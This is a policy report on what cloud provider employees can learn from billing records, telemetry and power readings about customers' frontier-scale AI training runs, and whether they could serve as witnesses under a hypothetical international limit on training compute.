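# What cloud provider employees can see of customers' frontier-scale AI training runs

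## Cloud staff, their customers and frontier training runs

Companies that develop large AI models often train them on hardware rented from a compute provider. Compute providers include the hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies (such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud), and the GPU clouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda that mainly rent out AI chips. A provider's employees negotiate the contract, install and repair the machines, and send the bill. They do this mostly without opening the customer's code or data, but they still learn something about the work that runs on the machines. How much they learn matters for AI governance because an agreement to limit the largest training runs would need people who can tell when a developer has broken it.

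A training run is the process that produces a model. A frontier-scale run is among the largest of its time, taking roughly 10^26 arithmetic operations or more.

### Why a limit on training would need witnesses

States that agree to restrain their AI developers will want to know whether the other side is doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, says inspectors would have to check both that declared large uses of computing power comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. An undeclared run could take place in a hidden data centre, or in a known one on machines whose user has given a false account of them or none at all. With rented clusters, the problem is mostly undeclared runs in known data centres, since the provider already has records of the building and the chips.

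The RAND paper describes six largely independent ways of checking. One relies on security features inside the chips and two on devices attached to them. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence services. Methods that rely on people are available now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same point and predicts that whistleblowers and interviews will be critical if states need verification soon. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes would be, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

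The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that would protect employees, contractors and suppliers who report prohibited training in good faith (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The treaty would also void any non-disclosure agreement that prevented them from reporting. These protections would presumably cover engineers at cloud companies.

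No agreement of this kind is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one does not exist. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had described an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding does not cover training, and no written statement from the leaders' meeting contains it, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A limit on training runs therefore remains hypothetical, and one can judge whether cloud staff could notice a breach only from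 what they see today.

Cloud provider employees add to the number of possible witnesses to a training run, although they know far less about it than the developer's own researchers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3. The GPT-4 list appears to leave out the staff of Microsoft Azure, whom OpenAI's paper thanks separately for designing and managing the infrastructure. Provider employees also do not depend on the developer for their salary or shares, and they may stay in place for longer than its researchers. If AI systems take over much of the research, fewer researchers will be left who could talk, but data centres will probably still need people to build and maintain them.

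Cloud staff have limited independence because their employer earns money from the run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes sting operations whose targets would include chip owners willing to rent to covert projects. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require providers to report violations on their machines and treat failure to report as a sign of complicity. This duty would be fair only if the provider's staff could recognise a violation, which depends on what a training run looks like from outside.

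### How a training run works

A modern AI model is largely a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text or other data through the model (the forward pass) and measure how far the output is from the target. They then work back through the model to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass) and update the weights. A large run repeats this with new batches for weeks or months.

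The amount of arithmetic in a training run depends on the size of the model and of the data. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the forward pass takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, a ratio that *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) also uses. A common estimate of the total is therefore 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of tokens. A model that uses a trillion weights per token passes 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

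A training run of 10^26 operations is too large for one chip. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in low-precision arithmetic, and training commonly achieves around half of that, according to the figures Baker and colleagues use. At 10^15 operations a second, the run takes 10^11 chip-seconds, or nearly 1.2 million chip-days. 20,000 chips would finish it in about two months. More precise arithmetic halves the chip's peak speed, so the same run would take closer to four months.

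Developers divide the work in two main ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. Before the next step, all the groups must average the changes they have calculated so that the copies stay identical. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a different set of the model's consecutive layers. It sends intermediate results to the next group in the forward pass and corrections to the previous group in the backward pass. Developers split each batch into small portions and feed them in one after another to keep the later groups from standing idle. Large runs usually combine both methods.

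This division of labour makes training visible from outside. Thousands of chips compute, then exchange large amounts of data over the interconnect (the fast network that joins them), and repeat this cycle with little change for weeks. A single slow or broken chip can hold up the rest, so the people who look after the hardware quickly learn of faults. The job also saves copies of the weights at intervals so that it can restart after a failure, and each save sends a burst of data to storage.

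Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, needs only the forward pass. One server or a small group of chips can handle a request without exchanging data across the whole cluster, and the load tends to rise and fall with the number of users. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training, also uses inference. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores them, and the chips adjust the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Producing the attempts is the inference step, which can account for most of the chip time and can run on machines with fairly modest links between them. An engineer who recognised a large amount of inference on a customer's chips therefore could not rule out that the customer was training a model.

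### The thresholds in law

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act currently presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, also known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Both laws impose duties related to large models, but neither forbids developers to train them.

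Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the US government, until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Rahman and Tajdari record both dates. The Commerce Department's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 used the same threshold to decide which model weights needed an export licence. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

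The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets far lower limits. It would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. It would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed above, 16 such chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, while a cluster of 20,000 would need 14 hours. A customer renting a large cluster could therefore start and finish a prohibited run overnight, while the provider's office staff were at home. Staff would have weeks to notice a run that breached a limit of 10^26.

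### Which staff meet which trace

Providers collect data about their customers for billing, marketing, service analysis, optimisation and legal duties, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud*. At a minimum, they have billing information, and they can access basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Different departments hold these data. The table below combines the records that Heim and colleagues describe with the kinds of employee whom Baker and colleagues list as possible witnesses, and fills in the rest from each department's ordinary work. Companies divide the tasks differently.

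| Staff | What reaches them in ordinary work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sales staff and capacity planners | The customer's name; how many chips it wants, of what type, from when and for how long; whether all of them must share one interconnect | What the customer does with the chips after delivery |
| Billing and finance staff | The paying company; hours, storage and other services on the invoice | What the machines computed in those hours |
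| Network and reliability engineers | Telemetry, meaning automatic measurements such as chip utilisation, temperature, power and network traffic; alarms and faults | The model, its purpose and sometimes the customer behind an account number |
| Support engineers | Fault reports, and whatever logs and settings the customer sends along with them | The parts of the run that work without trouble |
| Data-centre technicians | Racks, cabling, failed parts, cooling and power supply | The software on the machines, and often the customer's name |
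| Compliance and abuse teams | Identity and ownership documents, complaints, enquiries from authorities | The technical scale of the work, unless they ask the engineers |

The type of contract affects how much the provider's engineers can see. They see less when a customer rents bare metal, which means whole machines without the provider's software layer. On a managed cluster, the provider also runs the job scheduler, health checks and repairs, so its engineers may see when each job starts and how many chips it uses. In either case, the knowledge is spread among employees. A planner may know that a laboratory has reserved 20,000 chips but never look at a traffic graph, while the engineer who watches the graph may have no reason to ask who the customer is. Contracts and company rules also limit how much of a customer's work anyone may examine.

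### Four questions about a run

To say that a customer has broken a limit, someone at the provider would have to know whose run it is, how much compute it uses, whether it is training, and whether it is permitted.

The customer file may not show whose run it is, because the name on the contract may belong to a subsidiary, a reseller or a shell company. The amount of compute depends on the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast they actually worked, and a customer can split a large reservation among many jobs. Staff have to infer from outward signs whether the work is training. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably develop techniques to recognise frontier training and measure its compute, using data they largely already have access to. That judgement about feasibility needs testing against actual cases.

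Whether a run was permitted is harder to determine, because nothing in the hardware shows it. Suppose an agreement banned runs above 10^26 operations without a licence, and a network engineer correctly worked out that a customer had trained on 20,000 chips for two months. The traffic would look the same whether the customer held a licence, had declared the run at half its true size, or had not declared it at all. A run that stays below the limit on this provider's machines may also continue one that began elsewhere, and the AI Act's threshold, for example, applies to the cumulative total. Compliance with rules about content is even harder to check. Heim and colleagues found that a provider cannot verify what type of data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a required test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

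The engineer would therefore need to know both the rule and what the developer had told the authorities. Few provider employees have reason to know either. Past whistleblowers were usually much better placed. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that at least 90% of the people in its sample worked for the organisation at fault, and at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Only two were certainly outsiders. One was Harry Markopolos, the financial analyst who studied Bernard Madoff's reported returns and concluded that they could not be genuine. He is perhaps the closest parallel to a cloud engineer with a suspicious traffic graph, though he had Madoff's claims to test. The sample is small and consists of well-known cases in which the report succeeded, so it is weak evidence about outsiders who suspected something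 and kept quiet.

Baker and colleagues propose to close the gap by showing employees the relevant parts of the declaration. An employee would go to a building secured by the inspectors and use a supervised computer to read the claims about his or her own work. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but unable to see the screen. The inspectors could use a cryptographic fingerprint of the file to check that the employee had read the same declaration they had received. This would make a cloud engineer's task much easier, because he or she would only have to check whether the stated number of chips and the dates matched what had happened in the data centre, not judge whether the run was lawful.

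The arrangement assumes that the companies and their government will allow employees to go. Amazon Web Services has around 100,000 employees, and Baker and colleagues consider it impractical to send everyone from a company of that size. They would limit the visits mainly to the most relevant staff, so somebody would first have to establish who at the provider would have noticed the run.

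## Reservations and bills: the records every provider keeps

The search for a likely witness can start in the billing department, because every provider has to charge for chips and hours and therefore has employees who know how much hardware each customer rents.

Heim and colleagues published an early and detailed account of the records behind those bills. They held six interviews with large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and read the 2022 to 2024 privacy policies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Lambda and FluidStack. Their account therefore describes practice in those years, largely as the companies presented it. No major provider had published its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage, but Heim and colleagues reason that each must have accurate internal systems for this.

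### Five kinds of record

Heim and colleagues sort the information into five categories. In the table, a node is a single computer, which may hold several AI chips.

| Kind of record | Examples | Did providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and amount of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
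| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between nodes | Yes, to keep the service healthy | In part, by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some providers did | In part, again probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | The question arises only if the provider asks the customer to declare them |

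Billing records are the hardest to falsify. Customers have reason to dispute hours they did not use, and providers have reason to notice chips that nobody pays for, which helps keep the records accurate. Identity details are much weaker evidence because the customer supplies most of them, so a provider may know how many chips it rented out each hour and still be wrong about who used them.

Providers keep these records for as long as the law or their own business requires. An analyst could therefore look into a run months after it ended, whereas a technician would have to rely on memory.

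Code, data and training settings are customer content, which providers normally cannot keep or inspect. Lu (2025), a note in a Harvard law journal titled *Compute Monitoring*, warns that such monitoring raises significant constitutional concerns in the United States if it requires access to encrypted user data. Providers can count chip-hours without that access, because they create the usage records themselves while running the service.

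### From chip-hours to operations

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer used, or could have used. In its simplest form it is one multiplication:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The bill shows the number of chips and the time billed, and the type of chip determines the peak speed. The bill does not show utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach on the job, so the analyst has to assume a value.

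A training run of 10^26 operations that lasts 90 days at 34% utilisation needs about 38,000 H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the more precise of the two common formats, so at 34% utilisation it performs about 336 trillion a second. Over 90 days, or nearly 7.8 million seconds, each chip performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations.

In a footnote, Heim and colleagues give a much higher figure for the same run, around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but they do not show the calculation. At 989 trillion operations a second per chip, 60,000 chips would be right only if utilisation were about 22% or the run lasted about 60 days. The shorter duration is a plausible source of the discrepancy, because two of the same authors, Heim and Egan, had used it a few months earlier. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service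 (IaaS)* (2023), a submission to the US Commerce Department, they calculated that 10^26 operations in 60 days at 40% utilisation would take at least 48,000 H100s.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Its last row assumes the faster 8-bit arithmetic used in the earlier estimate of 20,000 chips for two months.

| Duration | Arithmetic | Utilisation | H100s needed for 10^26 operations |
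|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 16-bit | 34% | about 38,000 |
| 90 days | 16-bit | 22% | about 59,000 |
| 60 days | 16-bit | 34% | about 57,000 |
| 60 days | 16-bit | 40% | about 49,000 |
| 60 days | 8-bit | 50% | about 19,000 |

A billing analyst knows the duration of the rental but has no record of the arithmetic format or the utilisation, both of which vary considerably. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Their estimates are for the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links between chips. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the body and 1% to 10% in the appendix, because that stage consists largely of inference, which uses the chips less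 efficiently.

The run of 38,000 chips for 90 days comes to about 83 million chip-hours. At 15% utilisation, those chip-hours would produce only 4.4 × 10^25 operations, less than half the limit. An analyst who applied a pre-training utilisation figure to a customer doing mostly reinforcement learning would overestimate the total by several times.

Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a larger example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. xAI used its own data centre, so no cloud company billed it for these hours. A customer who rented 100,000 H100s would take about 102 days to use that many hours and would pay about $490 million at the rental price Epoch AI assumes, around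 $2 per H100-hour.

At 34% utilisation, 246 million chip-hours yield about 3 × 10^26 operations. To reach Epoch AI's total of 5 × 10^26, the chips would have had to average 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is high. If xAI used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, about 29% of the 8-bit peak would have been enough. Errors in the inputs could also explain the gap, since Epoch AI cautions that it relied largely on public statements by xAI, which are often vague. For the previous model, Grok 3, R&D World gives a reported total of around 200 million GPU-hours and Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which together imply an even higher 65% of the 16-bit peak.

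The uncertainty would not change the verdict for Grok 4, because both 3 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 are well above a limit of 10^26. An error of the same size could change the verdict for a customer whose compute, as estimated from the bill, was near the limit.

Even so, a provider's staff start with better information than most outsiders. When a developer publishes no details of its hardware or data, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A billing analyst has an exact count of the chips and hours, but doesn't know how many of those hours went into any one model.

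### The most a customer could have done

Multiplying all the chip-hours on a bill by the speed of the chips gives what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget, which is an upper bound on the compute used in any single run. The bound is strict only if the analyst assumes 100% utilisation. On that assumption, a customer needs at least 28 million H100-hours to perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 14 million in 8-bit. A customer who rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days accumulates 10.8 million hours and cannot have carried out such a run on those machines. An analyst could rule out the great majority of customers this way without learning anything about their work.

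Heim and Egan recommended that providers use the same records to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the legal threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 operations and 34% utilisation, the warnings would come at about 41 million and 66 million H100-hours. Heim and Egan expected the warnings to concern very few companies, because fewer than a dozen actors were then training at or near this scale.

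Such an alarm would now go off so often for the largest customers that the provider's staff could not use it to tell whether a customer had trained a model above the limit. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 34% utilisation, the whole site would perform 10^26 operations in about five days. OpenAI's total, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, would take about two days. The number of customers who would set off the alarm is probably growing too. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 operations in its data and projected around 30 by the start of 2027.

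Some of the rented chips answer requests from users. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026 describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when the provider's sales staff sign the contract, even Anthropic may not know what a given chip will do.

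Experiments take up much of what remains. Denain and Wu compared three developers' research computing costs with the estimated cost of their final training runs, which produced the released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the last two both Chinese developers. The rest paid for trial runs at various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released. The final runs' share of computing operations may be somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

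MiniMax, which rents all its research computing from cloud providers, shows how this could mislead an analyst. It spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that would buy 47 to 94 million chip-hours, or 0.6 to 1.1 × 10^26 operations at 34% utilisation. If one provider had supplied all of them, its billing staff would have seen a customer close to the limit or just over it. But the final runs for all the models MiniMax released in 2025 made up less than a quarter of the spending, and none of them would have come near 10^26 operations.

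Customers can also pay for chips that stand idle. Sean (2026) reports in the newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay its three main cloud suppliers at least $276.2 billion in total, even for capacity it doesn't use. Payment under such a contract doesn't prove that the machines did any work. Idle chips are probably a minor source of error at present, though, because Anthropic also states in its filing that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its computing power.

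### Measuring what the chips did

A provider can narrow its estimate of a customer's compute by measuring the hardware's utilisation instead of assuming it. Heim and colleagues call the result an empirical compute budget. The measurements can come from counters inside the chips that record how many instructions they have executed, or from the rate at which data moves in and out of their memory. Suppose a customer reserves 38,000 H100s for 90 days, and measured utilisation averages 20% where the analyst had assumed 34%. The estimated total falls from 10^26 operations to about 5.9 × 10^25, which puts the customer below the threshold.

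These readings are available to engineers, but not at every provider. Reading the counters may require a tool from the chip's manufacturer and generally requires privileged software on the machine, which a provider does not have when it rents out bare metal. The provider can still measure power and network traffic from outside the machine. Power is only a rough guide because consumption does not rise in proportion to the work done, so engineers would first have to calibrate it for each type of hardware.

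Even an accurate total is only an upper bound on the operations used by any one run, because the counters add up all the operations on the rented chips, including failed jobs, small experiments and answers to users. To assign operations to a particular run, the provider must also know which chips were working together, and on what task. Its network plan helps a little, since two nodes that cannot exchange data within the cluster are unlikely to share a large job. Software that sorts jobs by their measurements could help more. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier with 95% accuracy in research conditions, but warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

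### Duration and traffic

A provider can use the length of a run to convert a number of chips into a number of operations and to calculate the rate of work. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate as well as the total, since a customer might train a model partly on one company's machines and finish it on another's. A customer who used 38,000 H100s for 45 days and then left would have performed only half the operations needed to reach the limit of 10^26. At that rate, though, it would have passed the limit in 90 days, so the provider would have a reason to ask where the model went next.

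How well a bill shows the length of a training run depends on the type of contract. When customers rent nodes on demand, providers charge by the hour or even by the second, so the invoice shows roughly when the work began and ended. Customers with reserved capacity pay for the whole period, so a month of continuous training costs the same as a month of small experiments. The start and end of a run then appear only in hardware measurements or in job scheduler records, if the provider runs the scheduler.

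The length of a contract is a poor guide to the customer's training runs. Anthropic's agreements with its suppliers last from one to 20 years, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which summarises a report by Fortune. A five-year contract could cover dozens of training runs or none. A short reservation of a very large cluster would reveal more about the customer's plans, since few other jobs need so many connected chips for only two or three months.

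Traffic into and out of the cluster is another clue, and providers already meter it because they charge for some of it. A cluster that serves users sends a steady stream of short answers to many different internet addresses, often with a dip at night. Heim and Egan expected a training cluster to communicate much less with the outside, since nearly all its traffic runs between its own chips. The training data add little traffic by comparison. At roughly four bytes per token, the 17 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a 10^26 run amount to about 70 terabytes, which is less than 0.1 gigabits a second for the entire cluster when spread over 90 days.

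A busy chip cluster with little outside traffic is therefore probably not serving the public. It may not be training a large model either, because running experiments and generating synthetic data can also produce little outside traffic. Heavy outside traffic doesn't rule out training, since a customer could train on half the chips and serve users from the other half. Traffic readings are most informative when the provider can see them separately for each group of nodes, but a monthly invoice may show only the total.

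### What a billing analyst could answer

Suppose a customer has reserved 40,000 H100s on a single interconnect for six months, and an analyst has only the customer file, the order and the invoices.

A provider employee would probably have a good idea who is renting the chips. In late 2023, according to Heim and Egan, a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, and a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars called for closer scrutiny of the buyer. The customer named on the contract may still be a front for someone else, so Heim and colleagues suggest that providers adopt the stricter checks that banks apply to risky clients, including finding out who ultimately owns the company. In early 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making identity checks compulsory for foreign customers.

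Her records are strongest on the amount of compute. Six months on 40,000 chips comes to about 175 million chip-hours, or roughly 2 × 10^26 operations at 34% utilisation. She could be confident that the customer had enough capacity for a run above the limit, but not that such a run took place.

She would have only circumstantial evidence that the customer was training. Heim and Egan point out that a company that wants chips only to serve users can spread them over several data centres, so an order for 40,000 chips on one interconnect suggests training. Low charges for outgoing data would strengthen the suspicion. She could not tell from either record whether the customer was doing one large run or 20 smaller ones.

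The analyst can't tell from her records whether the work was permitted, unless somebody shows her what the developer declared to the authorities. If the developer declared 10,000 chips at her company, the invoice for 40,000 would contradict the declaration. But a developer who wanted to hide a run would have little reason to lie about the number of chips, because it could declare all 40,000 and claim to be training several smaller models, each below the limit. Heim and colleagues foresee declarations of this kind and expect providers to check them against actual usage. To do this, the analyst would need an engineer who knew which chips had been used for the same job, and for how long.

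## OpenAI at Microsoft and the clusters rented from CoreWeave

What a provider sells largely determines whether it has an engineer who knows which chips worked on the same job. Microsoft has designed clusters around the needs of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and engineers from the two companies have worked together to keep the clusters running. CoreWeave rents very large clusters to a few big customers, and its biggest customer in 2025 was Microsoft.

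### Clusters for a known developer

In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, built for OpenAI. *Microsoft supercomputers*, an online reference page, reports that the company had a machine with 14,400 H100s by November 2023 and claimed about six months later to be adding the equivalent of five such machines every month. That is 72,000 H100s a month, nearly twice the 38,000 needed to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation. Delivering a cluster big enough for a frontier-scale run had become routine work for Microsoft's construction and network teams.

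Engineers who design a cluster for one developer know who the customer is long before the first job starts, and an anecdote from March 2024 suggests they may know much more. Kyle Corbitt, who ran a start-up called OpenPipe, wrote on X that he had spoken to a Microsoft engineer on the project to build a training cluster for GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model. According to TrendForce's *AI Confronts an 'Energy Crisis'?* (2024), the engineer warned that putting more than 100,000 H100s in a single US state might bring down the power grid. The story is second-hand, nobody has named the engineer, and TrendForce itself called it speculation. If it is accurate, one engineer knew the customer, the intended model and the rough number of chips, and told someone at another company. Semafor's *Microsoft Azure CTO* is a sounder source on power limits in general. It reports that Mark Russinovich, Azure's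 chief technology officer, expects power supply and other constraints to limit the size of a single data centre, but his remark does not concern any particular customer's run.

Microsoft's staff are usually more discreet. Nidhi Chappell, a Microsoft manager, presumably knew how many chips Microsoft had connected for OpenAI's training, but she told The Next Platform that she could not share the number. When the interviewer guessed 80,000 to 100,000, she said only that it was "a pretty big number".

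A cluster built for OpenAI may be for training, inference or both. In October 2025 Microsoft put into service more than 4,600 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for OpenAI. Microsoft said clusters of this kind would allow "model training in weeks instead of months" as well as fast inference. Nvidia's Ian Buck described the same cluster as purpose-built for OpenAI's inference (*Microsoft Azure Unveils World's First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*). A technician who installed the racks could not have learned from these announcements which use came first.

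The size of a cluster doesn't identify the customer either, because Microsoft also trains its own models. *MAI-1*, another reference page, reports that Microsoft trained one on about 15,000 H100s and a later one, MAI-Base-1, on 8,192 GB200s joined by a single network. MAI-Base-1 appears to use about 35 billion weights per token, and Microsoft pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the pre-training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the 10^26 limit. An engineer who sees more than 8,000 recent chips training one model therefore can't assume that the run is near the limit.

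### What the power readings revealed

Microsoft's engineers had to look at the jobs more closely because large training runs can disturb the electricity supply. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) includes power readings from a large training job on racks of H100s, but does not name the customer or give the number of chips. Of the paper's 57 authors, 39 did the work at Microsoft, 12 are from Nvidia and six are from OpenAI.

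Each chip draws close to its rated maximum power while it calculates. When the chips stop to combine their results, the power can fall almost to the idle level. All the chips in the job do this together, so the changes add up to one large swing. In the job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the swing's energy lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second (one cycle every five seconds to one every third of a second). In extreme cases, the power of a single data centre can swing by tens of megawatts. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes the same effect when one pre-training job occupies most of a cluster.

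These power readings provide much of the information that a billing analyst lacks. Racks whose power rises and falls in step are probably working on the same job, and the pattern's start and end dates show roughly how long the job lasted. The size of the swing also sets a rough minimum for the number of chips. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts. If each chip's power fell by 500 watts when it switched from calculating to communicating, a swing of 10 megawatts would take 20,000 chips. A large job can still produce a small swing, because developers can make the chips communicate while they calculate.

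An engineer can learn little about the model from the readings. If 20,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second and a training step takes five seconds, the step uses 10^20 operations. That could be a model using a trillion weights per token on a batch of 17 million tokens, or one using 100 billion weights per token on a batch of 170 million. The engineer would need to know which to check a limit on model size, but not to check a limit on total operations.

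Power swings also give the provider a reason to work closely with the customer. If the swings match a natural frequency of a turbine or a long transmission line, they can damage equipment or make the grid unstable. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly, which fills the pauses in training with useless multiplications to keep power use level. Firefly shares the chips with the training job and processes their power readings every millisecond. It may need retuning whenever the customer changes the job. In most virtual machines from the large clouds, the customer's software controls the chips directly, so the provider cannot run a program like this without the customer's help. An engineer who tuned it for OpenAI would learn the timing of OpenAI's training jobs in detail.

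Newer hardware makes that collaboration less necessary. *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (BrijeshW, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes a feature that Microsoft and Nvidia developed for the GB200 chip to stop its power from falling below a set floor. The provider can set the floor from outside the customer's virtual machine. Choukse and colleagues also recommend batteries in the racks, which would smooth the load on the grid. A power company would then see much less of the rhythm, but a meter between the battery and the chips would still detect it. The floor alone doesn't hide the rhythm completely, because each chip's power can still vary by at least 20% of the rated maximum.

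Choukse and colleagues also want a safety system that continuously scans a data centre's power for dangerous frequencies and slows or disconnects machines if necessary. If the provider stored the readings, it would have a record of when large synchronised jobs ran. Researchers have tested software that recognises training from such signals, but Microsoft's engineers had little need for it because they already knew the job was training.

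According to a footnote, six of the 39 Microsoft authors had left the company by the time the paper appeared. Inspectors looking for witnesses could approach former employees like these without asking Microsoft to make current staff available.

### CoreWeave's largest customer is another cloud

*AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports from the company's IPO filing that more than half of its $1.9 billion revenue in 2024 came from a single customer. The two largest customers together accounted for about 77% of 2024 revenue, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. In 2025 revenue rose to $5.1 billion. Microsoft supplied about 67% of that, and no other customer reached 10%.

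Microsoft's share is about $3.4 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed rental price of $2 per H100-hour, this would buy 1.7 billion chip-hours, enough for about 20 training runs of 10^26 operations at 34% utilisation. The real figure will differ because CoreWeave also rents out newer chips and charges for storage and software, but its staff were clearly looking after enough hardware for frontier-scale training.

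CoreWeave's employees may not have known who was using the capacity that Microsoft rented. Maginative's *Microsoft Deploys World's First Production GB300 Supercluster for OpenAI* notes that Microsoft rents from specialist GPU clouds to supply the projects that need the most chips. The people running jobs under Microsoft's contract could be Microsoft's own researchers, OpenAI's or another Azure customer's. OpenAI also has its own contract with CoreWeave, in which it committed in September 2025 to pay up to about $6.5 billion by May 2031, so it could be using CoreWeave's machines under both its own name and Microsoft's. A support engineer who regularly spoke to the users would probably find out who they were, but a technician replacing a cable might see only an account number.

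CoreWeave is probably becoming less dependent on one customer. At the end of 2025, no customer accounted for more than 35% of the revenue that CoreWeave expected from signed contracts, compared with 85% for the largest a year earlier. Meta had committed up to $14.2 billion. CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and named OpenAI among the customers that had expanded their business with it. With more large customers, staff would find it harder to guess from a cluster's size alone who was using it.

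### Health checks, repairs and job records

CoreWeave's *Node lifecycle* describes how the company tests each node before handing it to a customer and keeps monitoring it afterwards. CoreWeave says its monitoring software, Mission Control, watches for memory errors, fault codes from the chips and sudden changes in "collective execution time", which is the time a group of chips takes to exchange and combine results. This time can be measured only when chips are working together, so it gives information about the customer's job as well as the hardware. When a reading passes a set limit, the software can take the node out of service and start a recovery.

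Failures can also show an engineer which machines belong to one job. CoreWeave's *Ask an Engineer* quotes Meta's account of training Llama 3, according to which a single failed chip may force the entire job to restart. If thousands of chips stop and resume together soon after one of them fails, they were very likely running the same job.

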